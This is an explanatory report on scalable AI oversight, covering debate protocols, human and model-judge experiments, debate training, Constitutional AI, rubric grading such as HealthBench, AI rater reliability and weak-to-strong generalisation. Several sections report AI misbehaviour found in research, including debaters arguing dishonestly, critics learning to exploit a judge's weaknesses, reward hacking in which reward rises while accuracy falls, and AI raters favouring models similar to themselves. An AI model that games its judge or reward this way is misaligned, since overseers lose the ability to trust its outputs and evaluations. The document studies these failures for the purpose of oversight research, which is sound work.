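Debate would help little if the judge had to read a transcript as long as the original document. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculate the minimum number of bits (zeros or ones) that a judge must read from the question and the transcript.

Their main technique is cross-examination. Suppose the answer depends on a long calculation made of simple logical steps, each of which takes two bits and returns one. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts them all or gives the number of a step that he says is wrong. The judge reads that number, Alice's result for the step and its two inputs, then checks whether the result follows. For a calculation with s steps, the judge has to read at most

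log₂(s) + 3 bits.

That is 23 bits for a calculation with a million steps and 33 bits for one with a billion.

The judge can use the same technique to avoid a long check of the debate itself. Alice writes out the check, and Bob points to an error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for any question an efficient debate can settle, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The judge can't read many fewer, because someone who reads ℓ bits, choosing each one after seeing the last, can consult at most 2^ℓ different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on a million bits, the judge must be prepared to read at least 20.

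This is a strong result about the judge's time, but it shifts work to the debaters. The proof assumes they have unlimited computing power, and Alice may have to write out an enormous calculation. Bits are also an imperfect measure of human effort. Checking one logical step takes a moment, but deciding whether a medical study supports a claim might take an afternoon. Steps can also be hard to judge out of context. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a 2020 experiment in which each person saw only one step of an argument. Their judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

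### Flaws that neither side can find

A debater can point out a mistake only if they can find it. In 2020, the researcher Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which an argument contains a flaw that neither debater can find.

For example, a quick test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and finding the factors of a 600-digit number can be beyond any existing computer. Suppose Alice falsely claims that such a number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains none. Bob has run the quick test, so he knows that at least one of her claims is false, but not which. If he picks one at random, it will almost certainly be true and Alice will win. Questioning Alice doesn't help, because she doesn't know where the factor is either.

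Here the judge could run the quick test, but most disputes have no such test. Bob may have learned from many examples that a treatment doesn't work but still not know which of Alice's 1,000 statements about it is wrong. The judge can't tell an argument with a flaw that nobody can find from a sound one. Rejecting all long arguments wouldn't solve this, because an honest debater sometimes needs one.

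Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a first reply in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). It limits debate to questions that the honest side can work out step by step in a reasonable time, though some steps may require a person's judgement. An honest Bob can then follow the same procedure as Alice, compare his results with hers and point to the first difference. He wins even if Alice has exponentially more computing power. The lease might qualify if the models can apply its clauses and definitions in a fixed order, but Bob's impression that a treatment doesn't work would not, because it gives him no steps to compare.

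In 2025, the same three researchers proposed prover–estimator debate, which covers a broader class of questions. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims and argues that Bob's probability is too high or too low, and they repeat the process on that claim. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. With the 1,000 ranges, he could give each a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, and Alice couldn't show that any of these probabilities was badly wrong.

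However, an honest Alice would have the same difficulty if the number were prime, because she would have to persuade the judge that 99.9% should be 100%. The method therefore requires stability, meaning that small changes in these probabilities must not change the overall answer. The argument about the ranges does not meet this condition.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) aims to remove two further weaknesses of the 2025 guarantee. That guarantee holds on average over many questions, so debaters could still be dishonest on a small fraction of them. It also shows only that Bob has some winning reply to each dishonest strategy, and the reply may depend on Alice's strategy in complicated ways. In the new version, Bob has one honest strategy that works against any dishonest Alice on every question in the class, with very high probability.

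Alice again breaks up her claim and gives an answer for each part. Bob can dispute one part, or object that her conclusion depends too heavily on a few parts. Suppose Alice argues that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the 99 published papers on it are correct and support it. She says that 66 do. If she is wrong about the majority, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of finding a false one.

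If Alice instead says that 50 papers support the assumption, one false claim is enough to overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the rules, Alice loses if Bob points this out. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction, because people should be suspicious of an argument that rests on many fuzzy judgements and fails if one of them is wrong.

Each claim about a paper may also need breaking up. If the debate goes through three levels and Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each, then in one debate out of 64 he reaches a false claim that the judge can check. Repeating the debate about 190 times would expose a false conclusion 95% of the time. Checking every claim at the third level would take 99³, or about 970,000, judgements.

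Li and colleagues also prove that their method is instance-optimal, which means that on any particular question, no method can need fundamentally fewer queries if it can ask people for verdicts but can't use any structure in how they judge. The number of queries saved depends on the argument. If a proof has 1,000 steps and a single wrong step makes it fail, Bob has a one in 1,000 chance of picking that step at random, and the method saves nothing.

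Repeated debates also give a fallible judge more chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of true claims, an honest Alice would get through 190 debates without a wrongful rejection only about 15% of the time (0.99¹⁹⁰).

### Experiments with human judges

In early experiments in 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of argument didn't clearly improve people's answers to questions about long texts.

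Later studies had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues ran a similar experiment with language models as debaters. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues had GPT-4o debate claims about COVID-19 before 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 debate claims about ten scientific and technological developments.

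These studies compare debate with consultancy, in which one debater argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge can often ask questions. In every study the judge had two options, so guessing would be right half the time:

| Study | Subject | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | Hidden stories | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | Hidden stories | 88%, compared with 60% without help | Lower than with debate |
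| Rahman and colleagues | COVID-19 claims | 63.2% before, 70.1% after | 61.4% before, 60.0% after |
| Carro and colleagues | Science and technology | 41.3% before, 57.6% after | 51.3% before, 48.8% after |

Carro and colleagues had 507 participants across five experiments, but the debate figures in the table come from 92 of them and the consultancy figures from 80. They first asked each person a general question, such as whether humans have built supersonic aircraft. They kept the groups who answered right and wrong roughly equal in size, randomly dropping people from the larger group when necessary. As a result, 45 of the 92 debate participants started from a false belief.

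Participants then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it funded research and gave up. Someone who thinks no such aircraft existed will naturally prefer the second. This helps explain why the group's accuracy began at 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Despite the 16-point gain, this group alone doesn't show that people judge better than chance after a debate. With 92 people, the true accuracy after debate could plausibly be anywhere from 47% to 67%. Those who started from a false belief improved from 20% to 44%, still below chance. But 19 people switched from the wrong statement to the right one and only four switched the other way, which is good evidence that the debates moved people towards the truth.

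Two of the other experiments also had people read a debate and answer before discussing it. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, accuracy among the 324 people rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain is smaller than the headline figure, but the larger sample makes it more convincing evidence that people did better than chance.

The comparison with consultancy is less clear. The consultancy group started ten points higher, so it had less room to improve, and the final scores were only nine points apart. Groups of this size could easily differ by that much by chance. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without making them more accurate.

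Combining several judges also seems useful. When the team combined the votes of three judges who had read the same debate, weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further.

### How the experiments favour debate

Debate scored highest in the experiments that hid the story from the judge. The debaters could quote passages the judge could not otherwise see, and the judge could trust that the quotations were genuine. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the text. This suggests that some of the gain comes from finding evidence for judges rather than helping them weigh it.

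Hiding a text from the judge is a fair model of the 300-page lease, because a rater with twenty minutes can't read most of it. It is a poor model of a rater who reads a whole proof without understanding it, since quoting a line doesn't help someone who can't follow that line.

The usual form of consultancy also makes debate look better, because experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer about half the time. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the right answer and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong one. The overall figure of 60% is an average of the two cases.

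An ordinary assistant defends the answer it prefers, which may be right much more than half the time. If judges responded to it in the same way, consultancy would match debate's 70.1% accuracy once the consultant was right about 70% of the time. With a consultant that was right 90% of the time, judges would reach about 79% accuracy. These estimates are rough, because a consultant's honest mistakes might be more convincing than wrong answers it was assigned to defend, or might occur on questions that judges also find hard.

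Forced consultancy is still a useful test of what happens when a model deliberately argues for a false answer. Michael and colleagues found that many judges made mistakes because the consultant had obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. In the COVID-19 experiment, mainstream and sceptical participants each gained roughly seven points from debate.

Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, where 0 is perfect and always claiming to be 50% sure gets 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had said "50%" every time.

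### Debates with a weaker model as judge

People can't judge the many thousands of debates that training requires, so researchers also test weaker models as judges. The broadest early test, Google DeepMind's *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), covered mathematics, coding, logic, and questions about images and about texts hidden from the judge. Debate beat forced consultancy on every kind of task. It also beat letting the judge answer alone on questions about hidden texts, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

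Elasky and colleagues used a fairer baseline, in which a model wrote a solution to a programming or logic problem and defended it, so it never had to argue for an answer it had not chosen. In the debate version, a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. In both versions, a weaker judge saw the problem and the solution and decided whether the solution was correct.

The table shows how much the critic changed the judge's macro-F1. This score, from 0 to 100, gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything.

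| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change with debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt for the judge. The two smallest changes could be due to chance.

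Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones and the judge checked what the critic had written. If a critic claimed that a program failed on an empty list, for example, a good judge would work through that case. In the three successful pairings, judges that reached the right verdict had nearly always done some checking. In the other two, judges checked much less often once a critic was involved, and often just summarised the critic's view. Those critics were also no better than the judges at recognising correct solutions.

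Where debate helped, it lowered the share of incorrect solutions that judges approved by 7 to 10 percentage points. On code, adding a second consultant that defended its own solution didn't help judges as much as debate did, so the benefit came from criticism and not just from more text.

Further rounds of argument rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first message agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases. A single critique like those CriticGPT writes may therefore be enough for labelling a fixed set of answers.

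The explanation is still tentative because it rests on five pairings, and a program could check the answers in both tasks. Results for the model judges in the experiments by Carro and colleagues were also mixed. Of five commercial models without an assigned belief, only GPT-5.2 clearly improved after debate, from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although this could be chance. The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had less room to improve their answers than people's.

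### Letting the models settle their disagreement

Standard debate forces a debater to keep defending an answer even after the opponent has shown it to be wrong. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a cooperative alternative in which two models that give different answers look for the crux, the premise or step that causes their disagreement. After each exchange, each model keeps its answer or adopts the other's. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker model then judges the result.

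On three sets of expert-level questions, the judge was right 62.1% of the time with this method and 49.2% with standard debate. The study focuses on cases in which the two models disagreed and one was right, so 49.2% is about what the judge would get by guessing.

The reason for the gain is that the judge has less to decide. If the judge normally accepts an answer on which both models agree, then

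judge's accuracy ≈ P(both end up right) + P(they still disagree) × P(judge picks the right one).

Suppose the models agree on the right answer in 50% of cases, agree on the wrong answer in 20%, and still disagree in 30%. A judge who tosses a coin when they disagree will be right 65% of the time. The same judge would be right 50% of the time in a standard debate, where the models never agree.

Debate has a serious drawback when both models end up wrong, because neither then argues for the right answer. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason reliably, and they accept that a fundamentally dishonest model could defeat either method. Their result is encouraging for models that make honest mistakes, but debate was attractive mainly because it might also work on dishonest models.

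### Training models by debate

A judge that does well on a fixed set of debates may do worse once training rewards the debaters for persuading it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a model rather than people supplies the reward. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing the task well.

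The team used competition-style mathematics problems with known answers. In the baseline, a model wrote a solution and a weaker model judged whether its final answer was right. In debate, a critic also wrote an argument against the solution before the judge decided. The team trained one model as both writer and critic, and left the judge unchanged. They sampled eight verdicts from the judge. If six favoured the solution, the writer's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. These rewards did not depend on the answer key, so the team could use it to measure how often the solutions were correct.

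The highest accuracy on problems outside the training set was 72.6% for the baseline and 74.7% for debate. A model whose rewards were based directly on the answer key reached 77.3%. Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the accuracy that the baseline lost by using a fallible judge (2.1 of 4.7 percentage points).

The difference mattered more later in training. Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy stayed close to its peak and the judge remained about as good at recognising correct solutions. Staying near the peak is valuable on tasks without an answer key, because developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training.

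Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by making it answer briefly without reasoning first. The baseline then deteriorated faster, but letting the writer reply to the critic offset much of the damage. Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from such replies, but they tested judges on fixed models. Replies may matter more when the debaters are being trained to win, especially if the judge is weak.

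In another test, the team instructed the solution writer to give wrong answers. Training largely overrode the instruction, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak with or without a critic. This result is reassuring about one kind of bad behaviour, but Kenton and colleagues call the test relatively mild. An instruction in a prompt is probably easier to unlearn than behaviour acquired in training.

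In early debate trials with no limit on critique length, the critic learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses and won almost every time. The team prevented this with limits of up to 150 words, but a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that models trained by debate will normally learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them in some way.

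A separate experiment suggests that truthful critics can struggle to convince the judge, which limits their usefulness to developers. When the team trained a critic with the answer key, the critic learned to recognise correct solutions well. But when they rewarded it for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly.

Debate also requires more compute than the baseline, because half of each training batch goes to the critic and the model learns more slowly. The experiment used math problems with a single final answer and a judge similar in design to the debaters. No people took part, so it doesn't show how human judges would cope with models trained to persuade them.

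Human judges would probably find debates harder to judge as the models improved. Elasky and colleagues cite a 2025 study that compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system being overseen, but success rates fell in all four games as the gap widened.

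## AI raters and written rubrics

Google DeepMind's debate training used a model as the judge, but developers also use models as raters without any debate. An AI rater receives an output with written principles or a list of criteria, and returns a preference or a score. The developer uses this in place of a human label, either to train a reward model or directly as the reward. People still write the principles and criteria, and someone has to check whether the AI rater applies them correctly.

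### Constitutional AI

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model to avoid harmful replies without asking people which replies were harmful. The team wrote 16 principles and called them a constitution.

In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. It then criticised its own reply using one of the principles and rewrote it. It repeated this several times. The team trained a new model on the rewritten replies.

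The second stage used AI ratings. The new model wrote two replies to each prompt, and another model chose between them according to a principle drawn at random. One principle was to choose the reply that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". If the rater gave the first reply a 70% chance of being better, the label was 0.7 rather than 1. The team combined 182,831 of these comparisons with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and continued as in ordinary RLHF.

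When the AI rater reasoned before choosing, it became almost certain of nearly every choice. The team therefore limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which gave better results. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 99% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 4.6, while a 60% preference corresponds to only 0.4. Too much training still led to harsh replies and stock phrases, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

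Crowd workers judged the resulting model less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harm. But the comparison was biased towards the AI labels, because the instructions to workers had changed since the human labels were collected. The earlier workers had tended to reward evasive replies, whereas Anthropic told workers in the new test to prefer replies that explained their objections.

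With AI raters, a developer that changes its mind about evasiveness can rewrite a principle and produce new labels without hiring anyone. Outsiders can also read and dispute 16 principles, whereas hardly anyone could work out what standards tens of thousands of human labels reflect. However, Bai and colleagues admit that they chose the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and reading a principle doesn't reveal how the AI rater will apply it to a difficult case.

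### How a rubric becomes a score

A principle such as "choose the less harmful reply" leaves most of the judgement to the AI rater. A rubric leaves less by breaking a good answer into criteria that the rater scores separately. In HealthBench, a prominent example that OpenAI released in 2025, GPT-4.1 decides whether an answer meets each criterion. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a similar benchmark for Chinese medicine, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

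Every criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, excluding zero. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, give two examples. An answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics don't treat viral infections, and loses 8 for recommending a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. The score for a conversation is

score = points for all criteria met / total of the positive points available.

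*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) points out that a single conversation can score below zero because the numerator includes penalties.

Suppose a user has missed a dose of warfarin. In this rubric, only the last criterion comes from HealthBench:

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when the dose was due | +5 | Yes | Yes |
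| Explains what warfarin does | +3 | Yes | No |
| Lists signs of bleeding | +7 | Yes | No |
| Explains when to seek urgent help | +6 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests writing down the missed dose | +4 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends a double dose | −8 | Yes | No |

Answer A scores (25 − 8) / 25 = 68%, and answer B scores 15 / 25 = 60%, so the dangerous answer wins because it is more thorough. Even a 10-point penalty, the largest that HealthBench allows, would only make the scores equal. If the physician hadn't thought of the double dose, answer A would score 100%.

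A model can also score high on average and still miss at least one criterion on many questions. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, tested models on 615 questions from business school cases, using rubrics based on the instructors' solutions. The best of the three models in the main comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.6, met 88.4% of the criteria on average but met all of them on only 49.6% of questions. Patel and colleagues also note that their scoring doesn't check for false statements that the rubric doesn't cover.

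One alternative is to require an answer to meet several criteria together, so that strength on one can't make up for failure on another. *ClinConsensus* scores answers this way, using a threshold, and contrasts its method with HealthBench's. A strict rule would reject answer A, but it would also reject a good answer that omits one minor point. In training, it could give every attempt at a hard question a zero, so the model would learn nothing from them. A developer could avoid both problems by keeping partial credit but giving zero to any answer that meets a criterion marked as dangerous, though somebody would still have to think of the danger in advance.

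### Training a model against a rubric

Physicians can't write a new rubric for every question in a large training set. *Health-SCORE* (2026) describes a way to reuse rubrics they have already written. The team used an embedding model to turn each HealthBench criterion into a list of numbers, so that a program could group criteria with similar meanings. Experts in the field then reviewed the groups, moved misplaced criteria and removed outliers. The team wrote one general criterion for each of the 29 remaining groups and used these criteria as rewards for training.

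General criteria can be used to score answers to new questions, but they contain less medical knowledge. A rater can tell whether an answer states that antibiotics don't treat viral infections just by reading it carefully. To apply a more general criterion, such as "corrects mistaken beliefs about treatment", the rater also has to know which beliefs are mistaken, so an AI rater would have to supply some of the knowledge that the physician had put into the rubric.

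Training on these criteria also makes HealthBench a less independent test. A model could learn to ask for more context and list warning signs, which many of the physicians' rubrics reward, without becoming better at medicine in ways the rubrics don't cover. To check for this, a developer would need physicians to compare some answers without the rubric.

### Agreement with experts

Developers usually check an AI rater by comparing its verdicts with people's. For HealthBench, physicians also marked whether answers met certain criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians, usually two for each combination of answer and criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations, ranging from 19.2% on expressing uncertainty to 30.0% on asking for missing context. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians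 answering at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time.

Agnoli and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on a random sample of 3,000 graded examples. Its macro-F1 against the physicians was 0.707, slightly above the 0.681 that physicians reached against one another. This replicates a result from the original HealthBench paper. But the physicians' verdicts cover only 34 distinct criteria, while the benchmark has more than 48,000, so the comparison is weaker evidence about how well GPT-4.1 applies the criteria written for individual conversations.

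For longer professional work, OpenAI used experts' overall preferences instead. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected tasks from 44 occupations, including writing legal briefs and producing engineering designs. For 220 of these tasks, experts from the same occupation compared unlabelled work by models and professionals. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, far longer than the few minutes many raters get.

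OpenAI also built an AI rater from GPT-5. The team measured agreement by giving full credit when two graders reached the same verdict and half credit when one called a tie and the other chose a winner. The AI rater agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Coin tosses would be expected to score 50%, so the AI rater's margin over chance was about a quarter smaller than the experts'.

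The AI rater agreed less well with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with evidence that models often favour their own outputs. The rater also had no internet access and could run only Python, and the team left out 12 tasks that it couldn't grade reliably. OpenAI still recommends human experts and doesn't consider the AI rater a full substitute.

The experts' verdicts are an imperfect standard too. When other experts reviewed tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a professional, they judged GPT-5's work better in about 23% of their ratings and catastrophic in about 3%, for example because it gave a wrong diagnosis. A win rate counts a catastrophic failure as one loss, the same as a badly formatted slide.

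### Why agreement can't show that an AI rater is better than people

Agreement with people is a reasonable test of an AI rater if people are usually right. It fails on the outputs for which developers most need help. Suppose people are right on a share p of yes-or-no items, an AI rater is right on a share q, and their errors are independent. Then

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q).

For each percentage point the AI rater gains in accuracy, agreement changes by 2p − 1 points. This is a gain when people are right more than half the time and a loss when they are right less than half the time:

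| AI rater | Agreement if people are right on 90% of items | Agreement if people are right on 40% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Right on 70% | 66% | 46% |
| Right on 90% | 82% | 42% |
| Always right | 90% | 40% |
| Gives the same answers as people | 100% | 100% |

A developer who chose the AI rater with the highest agreement would always choose the one in the last row, along with all its mistakes. If that rater then learned to correct some of them, its agreement would fall, and the improvement would look like a fault.

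An AI rater can agree with people more than they agree with one another without being a better judge. Suppose that on each item 80% of physicians hold one view and 20% the other. Two physicians chosen at random agree 68% of the time, while an AI rater that always gives the majority view agrees with a random physician 80% of the time. Its agreement is just as high on items where the majority is wrong. GPT-4.1's result on HealthBench might therefore mean that it judges better than a typical physician, or only that it is good at predicting what most physicians would choose.

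People use an AI rater because they can't check the outputs themselves, but they trust it because it agrees with people on outputs that people did check. Agnoli and colleagues were in this position when they tested the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results. They had 41,180 criteria to grade and no clinical expertise, so they used GPT-4.1, which they trusted because physicians had validated it. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points. Of the Overviews whose rubrics named a specific false or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% contained it. The figures are useful, but if GPT-4.1 and the physicians who validated it made the same medical mistake, the team couldn't have noticed.

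Specific rubrics reduce the problem. A physician can spend an hour deciding what an answer about warfarin should contain, and the AI rater then only has to check whether the answer contains it. Someone without medical training could check most of the rater's verdicts. This is a better use of an expert's time than asking for a quick overall preference. The method works only for the points the expert listed, and only if the expert was right about them.

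Seeded questions, whose answers are already known, can show that an AI rater is more accurate than people on those questions. Applying that result to items nobody can check requires assuming that the AI rater's ability carries over.

### Faults that AI raters miss

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) found that an AI rater can do very well on one test with planted errors and still miss the errors in a slightly different test. They had a model insert one error into each of a set of replies to difficult prompts, mostly about mathematics and code. For example, the model removed the condition from a command meant to delete only inactive accounts, so the command deleted every account. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared an original reply with its damaged version, it preferred the original 97% to 99% of the time.

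Two other models then revised the damaged replies, once with a simulated user's explanation of the error and once without. The researchers selected the cases in which only the revision with feedback had fixed the error. The AI rater should have preferred that revision every time, but it could also call a tie. It preferred the corrected reply this often:

| Model that revised the reply | Planted errors | Problems raised by real users |
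|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, a small model | 80.9% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model | 54.6% | 34% |

In the first test, the two replies were almost identical apart from the error. In the second, the revisions also differed in other ways, and the AI rater tended to reward changes in style. The errors that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't fix without feedback were probably also harder for Gemini 3.1 Pro to notice. To test this, Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge the small model's revisions. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time on errors it could fix alone and 72.2% of the time on errors it could fix only with feedback.

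An AI judge also decided which revisions had fixed the problem. Its decisions agreed well with a human check for planted errors (kappa 0.81) but much less for real users' problems (kappa 0.24), so the right-hand column is much weaker evidence. The replies were too long and covered too many subjects for the researchers to have people compare the revisions on the same scale, so it's impossible to say whether human raters would have done better.

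Using several AI raters helps only if they make different mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. They measured the similarity of two models by how often the models gave the same answers, including wrong ones, beyond what their accuracy would predict. All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers accounted for the accuracy of the models being judged.

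One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The judge therefore ranked the weaker model higher, and it seems to have approved many wrong answers from both. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as they become more capable. The models in the study are now old, but Kohli found that nine newer judges were equivalent to about two independent votes, which suggests that the problem remains.

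The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that GPT-4.1 and o3 scored higher on HealthBench than physicians' own answers. This is one of the benchmark's best-known results, but GPT-4.1 was also the grader, which is a reason for caution. Although a specific rubric leaves less room for favouritism than a general preference does, a grader from another developer would make the comparison more convincing.

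AI raters also miss errors that depend on local knowledge. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether models can find cultural and linguistic errors in stories, ideas and advice written for readers in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. One text uses the scent of jasmine to make an Indonesian city seem pleasant, although many Indonesian readers would associate that scent with funerals. Forty-four native speakers helped with the annotation, and the dataset includes only errors that everyone who checked them agreed on.

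The best AI rater scored 0.51 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people had spotted themselves. The six best models had the most trouble with missing cultural context, finding only 19% to 31% of those errors. Giving one model definitions and examples of each kind of error helped it find more, but also increased its false alarms, so its F1 rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. Some of those false alarms may have been reasonable, since the dataset leaves out errors that people disputed.

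### Where AI raters do better

An AI rater should often be compared with a hurried person rather than an ideal expert. The AI rater that Jain and colleagues tested was more accurate overall than a majority vote of human raters. The language models that Nakamura and colleagues studied were far more consistent than crowd workers on texts that experts found easy. An AI rater doesn't get tired or lose pay by taking time to open a source, but it can be consistently wrong.

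AI raters can also grade far more work than human raters can. GPT-4.1 graded 41,180 criteria for Agnoli and colleagues, which would take a physician almost 700 hours at one minute each. Testing one model on the 220 GDPval tasks required 1,980 expert comparisons of more than an hour each, roughly a year's work for one person, and a developer could hardly repeat that after every change to a model.

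AI raters seem most reliable for comparing models' average scores. Patel and colleagues had three small models from different developers grade the same business answers. All three put the tested models in the same order overall, but they agreed on the order for only 35% of individual questions. In a smaller check, three people who had graded business students wrote their own rubrics and scores before seeing the automated ones. On ten shared assignments, the human and AI scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 means the same order. These results support using the AI rater to compare models over hundreds of questions, but give less reason to trust its score for any one answer.

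AI raters can also point out errors for people to confirm. In *JuICE*, the native speakers found an average of 2.26 errors per response, but the final dataset contains about seven, at least partly because the speakers also confirmed errors that two models had marked. They could recognise many errors that they had missed when reading alone.

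## Learning from raters who do not know the answer

Critiques, debates and rubrics are all meant to help someone reach a correct verdict. A developer could instead accept that many verdicts will be wrong or incomplete and try to learn something reliable from them anyway. Without correct answers to check against, such methods have to rely on an assumption, for example that a strong model already encodes the correct answer or that experts can at least recognise what is false.

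### Weak supervisors and strong students

Weak-to-strong generalisation occurs when a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and becomes more accurate than the supervisor. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proposed studying this at OpenAI with a small model in place of the human rater. They train the small model on correct labels and have it label new examples. A large model, the student, then learns from those labels. Another copy of the large model learns from correct labels, and its accuracy serves as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

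PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy).

If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 12 of the 20 points, or 60% of the gap.

The method assumes that the large model has already learned the task in training, so the labels only have to identify which of its concepts the developer means. If a model has learned the concept of correct code, labels that are right 60% of the time may be enough to identify it, provided the mistakes don't point to a different concept.

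Systematic rater errors can teach a student model the wrong rule. Suppose a supervisor approves every correct answer, but also every wrong answer that sounds confident. The rule "approve correct answers" fits most of its labels, while "approve answers that a hurried reader would believe" fits all of them. A strong student could learn either rule, but training favours the second because it fits the labels better. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, training only to fit the labels should make the student imitate the supervisor perfectly, giving a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

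The PGR doesn't show which mistakes the student has corrected. In the example above, the student makes 28 mistakes in 100 answers and the supervisor makes 40. The student may have corrected 12 careless mistakes and kept every mistake that came from persuasive writing.

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, with supervisors as weak as GPT-2. Ordinary training produced these results:

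| Task | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size |
| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

The last task is the one a reward model performs, so the poor result there matters most for RLHF.

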